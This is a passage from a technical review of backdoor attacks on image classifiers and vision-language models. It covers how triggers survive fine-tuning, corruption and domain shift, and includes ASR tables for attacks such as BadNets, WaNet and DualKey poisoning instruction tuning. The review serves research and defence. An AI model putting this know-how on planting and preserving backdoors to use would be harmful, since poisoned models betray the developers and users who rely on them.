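| Layers retrained to hide the backdoor | First few | Last few |
| Share of triggered images in that retraining | 50% | 10% |
| Stored statistics in that retraining | Frozen | None to freeze |

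Which layers hide the backdoor matters because owners often fine-tune only the last few. In VGG16, those last layers hide the backdoor, so fine-tuning disturbs them directly. In ResNet18, the layers near the input hide it, so the backdoor has to return through changes in later layers or in the stored statistics. In the machine-learning library PyTorch, freezing a layer's weights does not by itself stop its statistics from updating, so an owner can change the behaviour of layers she meant to leave alone.

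However, disturbing the hiding layers can't be the full explanation for VGG16. Its backdoor returned less strongly when Shin and Park fine-tuned only the layers they had used to hide it. They suggest that the preceding layers also need to adjust.

Shin and Park froze the stored means and variances while hiding the backdoor in ResNet18, but the early layers' weights still changed. These statistics may therefore be out of date when the owner receives the model, and fine-tuning would update them whether the images were clean or corrupted. This could help explain why the backdoor returns at all, but it explains less well why the backdoor sometimes returns more strongly after fine-tuning on corrupted images.

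Shin and Park write that updating the statistics alone reactivates the backdoor, but they report no figures for that case. An experimenter could test this in minutes by running corrupted images without triggers through the suppressed ResNet18, letting the running averages update while keeping every weight fixed, and measuring the ASR before and after.

An experiment would need four models to separate the effect of batch normalisation from that of the hiding procedure. VGG16 exists with and without batch normalisation, so the experimenter could take two copies of each version and hide the backdoor in the first layers of one copy and the last layers of the other. All four models would need the same share of triggered images and the same later fine-tuning.

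### Transformers and convolutional networks

A convolutional network processes an image by combining information from small neighbouring regions. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention, which gives each patch information from all the others or, in some designs, only from nearby ones. Attention might affect how well the transformer combines the parts of a faint trigger spread across the image.

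Most vision transformers also use layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation. Layer normalisation uses the same formula but computes the mean and variance from the features of the image being processed, usually one patch at a time, so it has no stored statistics to go out of date. If fog halved all the features in a patch, layer normalisation would undo the change without fine-tuning. A difference between a ResNet and a transformer could therefore come from normalisation rather than attention.

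#### A partial collapse under internal noise

Ren and colleagues also tested a small transformer, DeiT-small, in their experiments that added noise to hidden activations. They measured how spread out the predictions were using normalised entropy, which is 0 when every noisy run gives the same class and 1 when the runs are spread evenly over all classes. In backdoored convolutional networks, entropy fell close to zero under strong noise because nearly all runs gave the target class. In the backdoored DeiT-small, predictions first concentrated on the target class as noise increased, then partly spread out again.

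Ren and colleagues suggest that poisoned features distort parts of a transformer's internal representation without dominating all of it. The activation function is unlikely to explain the difference between transformers and convolutional networks. Transformers usually use GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, but Ren and colleagues' convolutional networks still collapsed onto the target class when trained with GELU. Network size is harder to rule out. In a family of convolutional networks with the same BadNets backdoor, the deeper ones concentrated their predictions more strongly, so a difference between DeiT and a ResNet may not be due to attention.

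The result suggests that the rate at which a transformer assigns images without triggers to the target class might stay lower under extreme internal noise, though not necessarily under noise on the image. It doesn't show whether a trigger works better or worse in a transformer with internal noise, because it concerns only images without triggers.

#### Weaker learning of the trigger

Transformers sometimes learn a backdoor less well in the first place. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the finest possible pattern as a clean-label trigger, making pixels alternately 10 grey levels lighter and 10 darker. It poisoned 20 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and trained several networks from scratch. The table gives the ASR on uncorrupted test images for four of them, including CCT, a transformer that begins with convolutional layers.

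| Network | Clean accuracy | ASR | ASR with the trigger doubled at test time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 94.6% | 95.7% | 99.99% |
| MobileNetV3 | 92.7% | 89.1% | 98.8% |
| CCT | 88.4% | 50.2% | 89.3% |
| ViT-Small | 83.8% | 35.8% | 79.6% |

With 100 poisoned images, the attack success rate at normal strength rose to 76.1% for CCT and 53.6% for ViT-Small. Yang and colleagues note that the networks with higher clean accuracy also tended to learn the backdoor better. They think the transformers may have had too little data, since transformers generally need more when trained from scratch.

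A second experiment supports this explanation. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet on 100 of its classes, with 520 poisoned images and a trigger of 16 grey levels. The ASR was 82.1% for ResNet-50, 84.5% for the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt-S, and 79.2% for the transformer Swin-T. Clean accuracy was also similar, between 81% and 83%. The dataset, trigger strength and type of transformer all changed between the two experiments, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference in results. Still, the gap of more than 50 points between ViT-Small and every convolutional network in the first experiment is clearly not a fixed property of transformers.

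Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, found a gap between ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on the full ImageNet, using an attack that gives each of the 1,000 classes its own faint trigger. With two poisoned images per class, the ASR was 72.0% for ResNet-18 and 5.1% for the transformer. With eight, it was 93.8% and 75.4%. But Lin and colleagues designed the triggers using a ResNet-18, which favours that network, and they attribute the gap to incomplete transfer between architectures. The checkerboard comparison is fairer in this respect because Yang and colleagues derived their trigger without a network. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the transformer also had a clean accuracy of only about 61%, against about 70% for ResNet-18.

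Differences between convolutional networks can be just as large. After compression, for example, WaNet's attack success rate was about 61 percentage points higher in ResNet18 than in MobileNetV2.

#### Why the starting ASR matters

The checkerboard results also show how different starting points can mislead. Replacing the doubled trigger with the normal one halves the trigger's contrast, somewhat as fog would, but leaves the rest of the image intact. The ASR then falls by 10 points in MobileNetV3 and by 44 in ViT-Small, which makes the transformer's backdoor look far more fragile.

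Most of that difference comes from the networks' starting points. On the bell-curve scale used earlier to separate trigger evidence from bias, MobileNetV3 drops by 1.0 and ViT-Small by 1.2, so both lose nearly the same amount of trigger evidence. The loss changes more predictions for ViT-Small because it starts near the middle of the curve, while MobileNetV3 starts near the top, where even a large loss changes few predictions.

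#### What accuracy on corrupted images leaves open

*In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) reviews experiments in which vision transformers consistently outperformed convolutional networks on ImageNet-C and two other sets of unusual images. Mondal and Jagtap attribute this largely to the transformers' reliance on overall shape, which corruption disturbs less than fine texture. They also warn that early comparisons often set large, heavily pretrained transformers against smaller convolutional networks. In one study they cite, the convolutional network ResNet-50 did as well as or better than the similarly sized transformer DeiT-small under strong adversarial attacks.

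Even a fair advantage in accuracy wouldn't tell us whether a backdoor survives. A robust network may preserve its evidence about the picture, about the trigger or about both, and the picture and trigger compete. In the earlier two-class model with both at strength 2, suppose a corrupted convolutional network retains 40% of each, and a transformer retains 80% of the picture evidence. Accuracy without the trigger is 79% for the first network and 95% for the second. The convolutional network's ASR is 50%. The transformer's could be lower, equal or higher:

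| Trigger evidence the transformer retains | ASR |
| --- | --- |
| 40% | 21% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 100% | 66% |

A network can use different features for a trigger than for ordinary objects, so transformers' reliance on shape suggests, but does not show, that they would preserve broad triggers better than fine ones. Swin-T learned the checkerboard almost as well as ResNet-50 did, although the pattern has no broad shape.

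The TeCo detector's results are closer to direct evidence. TeCo worked about as well on Swin as on WideResNet, so triggered images seem to respond unevenly to corruption in transformers too. However, the detection scores do not show which network kept the higher ASR.

### A matched comparison

Abad and colleagues ran the same five attacks on ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and the transformer ViT-B/16, and found that how well defences worked depended strongly on the architecture. On CIFAR-100, one defence cut the average ASR to about 7% in DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% in ViT-B/16. However, they didn't test corrupted images, and using the same attack settings doesn't ensure that each network learns the trigger equally well. None of these studies compares how corruption affects backdoors in different architectures while keeping clean ASR, clean accuracy and augmentation equal.

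ResNet-50, DeiT-small and ConvNeXt-T would be a good set for such a comparison. All three have between 20 and 30 million parameters. ConvNeXt-T uses convolutions with layer normalisation, so it would help separate the effect of attention from that of normalisation. The experimenter should pretrain all three on the same images and use the same augmentation, since transformers are often trained with strong augmentation, which could weaken a backdoor.

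She could then adjust the poisoning rate until each network has an ASR of about 70% on clean images, which leaves room for it to rise or fall. She would keep only models whose clean accuracies are within about a percentage point of each other. A patch, a checkerboard and a broad blended pattern would cover the main kinds of trigger. She would use the same controls as in the fine-tuning experiment proposed earlier, including measuring the no-trigger target rate and applying the trigger both before and after the corruption.

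Varying the number of poisoned images to match models on attack success rate (ASR) can confound the comparison. A transformer may need more poisoned images to reach 70%, and the extra examples could teach it a more robust version of the trigger. A second set of models trained with equal poisoning rates would show how much this matters. If ResNet-50 and DeiT-small lost the same amount of trigger evidence as each other in both sets, the choice between convolution and attention would have little effect on how a backdoor responds to corruption.

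## Shifts of domain in vision-language models

Images can be sharp and still differ in kind from a model's training images, as paintings differ from photographs. After this kind of domain shift, the trigger can keep exactly the pixels it had in training, in which case any change in ASR must come from what the network learned or from the rest of the input. The most detailed experiments on this use vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text.

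### Planting a backdoor during instruction tuning

A vision-language model typically connects a pretrained image encoder to a pretrained language model through layers that pass information about the image to the language model. Developers adapt it by instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples that each contain an image, a question and the desired answer. Training adjusts the weights, often only those of the connecting layers, to make each word of the answer more probable given the image, the question and the preceding words.

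An attacker who contributes some of the training examples can add a trigger to them and replace their answers. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, tested ten such attacks, mainly on OpenFlamingo, which combines CLIP's image encoder with a language model of about a billion parameters. They tuned it on image captions and, in the main experiments, gave 5% of the examples a trigger and an answer about a banana. The attack success rate (ASR) was the share of captions for triggered inputs that mentioned a banana. An earlier version, *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), includes results that the published version omits.

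Six attacks altered the image. BadNets added a 16×16 square of random noise at a random position, and the blended attack overlaid random noise on the whole picture at 20% opacity. The others were LowFrequency, WaNet, the input-aware attack and DualKey, which pairs an optimised patch with the word "Consider" in the question. Four attacks altered only the question. TextBadNets inserts rare letter combinations, AddSent inserts a fixed sentence, StyleBkd rewrites the question in Shakespearean English, and GCG adds an optimised string of symbols.

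False positives are less of a problem here than in a ten-class classifier, because a captioning model that misreads an image can mention thousands of things other than bananas. With only 0.1% of the examples poisoned, four of the six image attacks scored about 0.7% on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, probably because some of them contain bananas.

A control is still needed to show that the trigger causes the high ASR. In the 2024 version, WaNet reached an ASR of 99.3% on another model, BLIP-2, but that model's captions for untriggered images scored only 2.5 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions. With four of the other five image attacks, BLIP-2 scored between 48 and 74. A model that mentioned bananas in nearly every caption would produce both the high ASR and the low CIDEr score, even if the trigger had no effect.

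### Shifting images, questions and answers

Liang and colleagues assumed an attacker who doesn't know what data the users will have. Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data*, likewise argue that access to the original training data is often unrealistic. Liang and colleagues therefore altered the tuning set in one respect at a time:

- For images, the generator Stable Diffusion redrew the pictures in one of two styles. "Expressionism" had vibrant colours and simplified forms, while "Realism" had cold, muted colours and fine detail.
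- For questions, the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote longer or shorter versions.
- For answers, the same model cut the text to at most 20 words or lengthened it by at least 100.

They tested the tuned models on ordinary photographs from COCO and a second collection, Flickr30K. The shifts therefore create different kinds of mismatch:

| Shift | Tuning data | Test inputs | Mismatch between tuning and test inputs |
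| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image | Redrawn pictures | Ordinary photographs | Yes |
| Question | Rewritten questions | Ordinary questions | Yes |
| Answer | Shorter or longer answers | Ordinary photographs and questions | No, only the tuning data change |
| COCO to Flickr30K | Unchanged | Different photographs | Yes, but mild |

Only the last comparison tests the same weights on two sets of images. The other three, like Shin and Park's experiment, compare models trained on different data, although here the tuning data also contain the triggers.

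Liang and colleagues measured each shift by using CLIP to score how well each image matched its text. They took the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of scores before and after the shift, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely separate ones. The gap was about 0.60 for both image styles, just under 0.40 for questions and below 0.30 for answers.

### Results for each shift

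The table combines the image and answer results that Liang and colleagues reported in 2024. All values are ASR in percent, measured on COCO except in the third column.

| Attack | No shift | Flickr30K, same model | Expressionism | Realism | Shorter answers | Longer answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 99.5 | 100 | 7.7 | 14.3 | 98.7 | 94.8 |
| Blended | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
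| LowFrequency | 90.5 | 94.6 | 51.5 | 1.0 | 92.5 | 80.9 |
| WaNet | 70.2 | 81.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 94.0 | 90.7 |
| Input-aware | 53.2 | 48.4 | 32.7 | 7.5 | 80.8 | 45.1 |
| DualKey | 76.7 | 87.3 | 97.4 | 39.9 | 2.2 | 95.5 |

Image shifts weakened the attacks by far the most. They lowered the attack success rate (ASR) in 11 of 12 cases, often to almost zero, while caption scores on untriggered COCO photographs fell only from 85–91 to 82–84.

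Question shifts had much less effect. In the supplement, Liang and colleagues report an ASR between 96.9% and 100% on Flickr30K for AddSent, GCG and TextBadNets. The exception was StyleBkd, whose ASR was 23.5% after tuning on short questions and 13.4% after tuning on long ones, compared with about 25% before (estimated from the published ratios).

Under answer shifts, the ASR rose in six of the table's twelve cases and fell in the other six, which only partly supports Liang and colleagues' conclusion that these shifts generally helped the attacks. DualKey fell to 2.2% with shorter answers, and StyleBkd fell to 5% or less on Flickr30K. The published paper's main measure can't show a rise, because it divides the ASR after a shift by the ASR before it and caps the result at 1.

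Two inconsistencies make the answer results harder to use. LowFrequency's published ratio fits WaNet's starting rate, and vice versa, so the two rates may be swapped in the "No shift" column. If they are, shorter answers raised WaNet's rate by 3 points instead of 24, and LowFrequency's by 22 instead of 2. Several Flickr30K results labeled "expansion" in the supplement appear under "summary" in the 2024 version, and some labeled "summary" appear under "expansion".

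DualKey's results suggest that a single tuning run can be very unreliable. Its ASR was 76.7% with only original pictures, 1.2% when 20% of the pictures were Expressionist, 64.0% at 90%, 99.3% at 98% and 97.4% with only Expressionist pictures. The rise from 76.7% to 97.4% could easily be chance. Without repeated runs, the same doubt applies to the input-aware attack's rise with shorter answers.

The clearest increases in attack success are from COCO to Flickr30K, where WaNet and DualKey each gained about 11 points with the same weights. The rates are consistent with test sets of about 5,000 COCO images and 1,000 Flickr30K images, which are too large for sampling error to explain the gap. The increases are also unlikely to come from the models adding "banana" to captions without the trigger, because their caption scores for untriggered Flickr30K images were no lower than when the attacks had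 failed at a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

### Which triggers carry over

Liang and colleagues propose that a trigger carries over better when it is distinctive and does not depend on particular images or a particular model. The blended trigger and the failure of WaNet fit this account. BadNets does not, because its ASR fell to 7.7% even though its patch is also fixed. GCG's symbols carried over almost perfectly even though the attacker optimises them for a specific model. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the symbols' rarity in the tuning data, so distinctiveness seems to matter more than independence from the model.

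Trigger strength is another likely factor, since the blended trigger carried over best and also changed the images most. Based on the image-quality measure in the 2024 version, the typical change per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, is about 0.19 for the blended trigger, 0.10 for BadNets and 0.05 for LowFrequency.

Strength isn't the whole explanation, because a semi-transparent yellow oval with a change of about 0.07 reached 93.7% after Expressionist tuning and 77.0% after Realist tuning. However, Liang and colleagues chose the oval partly because it resembles a banana. They found it worked equally well with targets such as "chair" and "bomb" without domain shift, but didn't report this test for shifted images. They also didn't report how often a model without a backdoor mentions a banana when given a picture with the oval.

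The mixing experiments show more clearly what went wrong with BadNets. The table gives its ASR on COCO as redrawn pictures replaced more of the originals in the tuning set.

| Share of redrawn pictures | 60% | 80% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expressionism | 99.2% | 98.6% | 92.6% | 87.6% | 7.7% |
| Realism | 93.8% | 91.4% | 86.0% | 44.5% | 14.3% |

If the poisoning was spread evenly, only about one tuning example in a thousand was an ordinary picture with a trigger when 98% of the pictures were Expressionist. That many poisoned examples alone had given an ASR of 0.7%. The model must have learned something useful from the triggers on redrawn pictures, but it needed a few ordinary pictures to apply it to photographs. Liang and colleagues suggest that a model tuned only on redrawn pictures fails to separate the patch from the style around it.

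WaNet failed sooner, dropping to 45.2% when 60% of the pictures were Expressionist and to 11.4% when 80% were. Redrawing a picture alters the edges and textures where the warp shows, so the model probably learned a different pixel pattern from the one the warp produces in a photograph.

LowFrequency kept an ASR of 51.5% after Expressionist tuning but only 1.0% after Realist tuning, and this difference remains poorly explained. Liang and colleagues attribute it to Realism's greater distance from the original data, but by their own measure the two distances differ by less than 0.01. That measure is based on how well images match their text, so it could miss an important difference in the images themselves.

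### Does the model come to rely on the trigger?

The second explanation is that the trigger competes with the picture's content as evidence for the caption, as described earlier. If tuning makes the model rely less on the content, the trigger should determine the caption more often.

Liang and colleagues support this with CLIP scores, which measure how well an image and a text match. For each of four attacks, they compared how much an answer shift changed the scores of clean and poisoned pairs, then summed the difference between the two changes over all samples. The total was 94 for the input-aware attack, 29 for DualKey and 16 for WaNet, so scores fell more for clean pairs than for poisoned ones. For StyleBkd, which failed as an attack, the total was −269.

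This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't establish a cause. There are only four cases, and the researchers chose these attacks because their results were extreme. The plots cover roughly 15,000 to 20,000 samples, so a total of 94 averages only about 0.005 per sample on a scale from −1 to 1. It is unclear whether the text in each pair came from the tuned model or from the tuning set. If it came from the tuning set, the scores describe the data rather than what the model relies on. Answer length could also affect the scores, since CLIP reads at most 77 tokens (words or parts of words) and an expanded answer could exceed that.

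Answer length may be a simpler explanation for some of the results. The poisoned answers were short descriptions of bananas. If training gives every word equal weight, the shorter the clean answers are, the larger the poisoned examples' share of the total loss. The ASR should then be higher with shorter clean answers, as it was on COCO for every image attack except DualKey.

One trigger in the 2024 version comes closer to a direct test. It adds green and yellow tones, removes fine detail and adds noise. After Realist tuning, its ASR was 58.8%, compared with 1.0% for LowFrequency. But the yellow tones may have strengthened the trigger while the lost detail weakened the content. An experimenter could isolate competition by testing one tuned model on images with more and more of the main object hidden and the patch untouched, and measuring how often captions mention bananas with and without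 the patch.

### Domain shift and common corruption

Under either kind of change, the ASR depends on how much trigger evidence remains relative to content evidence. The image shifts left the BadNets patch on the test photographs intact, whereas corruption applied after the trigger can damage it. The ASR of BadNets still fell by at least 85 points because of what the model had learned to respond to, as happened when the patch moved by a few pixels in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

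The supplement also contains a small test based on ImageNet-C:

| Attack | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Brightness | Snow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blended | 98% | 95% | 100% | 97% |
| LowFrequency | 3% | 50% | 14% | 3% |
| Input-aware | 22% | 23% | 23% | 24% |

Liang and colleagues don't give the severity or say whether they corrupted the tuning images or the test images. The input-aware attack's ASR is nearly constant, which suggests that something other than the individual corruptions lowered it. LowFrequency withstood noise less well than a smooth trigger should, but its settings may not describe a smooth trigger. They place the change at position 31, 31 of a 32×32 window. If that refers to a cosine transform with positions numbered from 0, it is the finest pattern the window can hold.

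### Tests on classifiers and image encoders

The studies below test whether backdoors in classifiers and image encoders carry over to other image data, with results ranging from nearly complete success to complete failure. None of them repeats the experiment by Liang and colleagues.

*Exposing Functional Fusion* (2026) reports one of the strongest results. Its attack was trained only on ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet, and tested on five other datasets without retraining. The average attack success rate was 99.96%, and accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 83.1% for the baseline.

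*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reports results for BadCLIP on classes the attacker used when adapting the model and on classes that were new to it. Averaged over ten datasets, accuracy was 81.7% on the used classes and 68.9% on the new ones, while the ASR fell only from 99.0% to 96.7%. On the satellite images of EuroSAT, accuracy dropped by almost 44 points and the ASR by 3. The ASR fell far less than accuracy did, but it started so close to 100% that it had little room to rise.

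A backdoor can also pass from one model to another despite a shift in training data. In *BackWeak* (2025), a backdoored teacher network was trained on CIFAR-10, and student networks learned to copy its outputs on CINIC-10, which mixes CIFAR-10 with downsampled ImageNet images. The teacher's accuracy on CINIC-10 was 64.6%, yet the attack reportedly remained highly effective in the students.

Jin and colleagues provide better controls, because they also report the stricter count described earlier. They prepared a backdoor with one set of aerial photographs, RESISC, and the model's owner then fine-tuned and tested the model on another set, UC Merced. By the stricter count, the attack succeeded on 87.5% of images with ResNet-50, 48.9% with CLIP and 39.7% with DINOv2, another pretrained image encoder. The target class, "parking lot", looks similar in both datasets.

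Their experiment with digits had the opposite result. The attack succeeded on 45.2% of images when fine-tuning and testing both used SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. When the model fine-tuned on SVHN was tested on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the rate was 1.1%. It was 0.04% when the owner fine-tuned on MNIST instead, although that model classified 99.4% of MNIST images correctly. The ten classes were the same throughout, so shared labels and high accuracy aren't enough for a backdoor to carry over.
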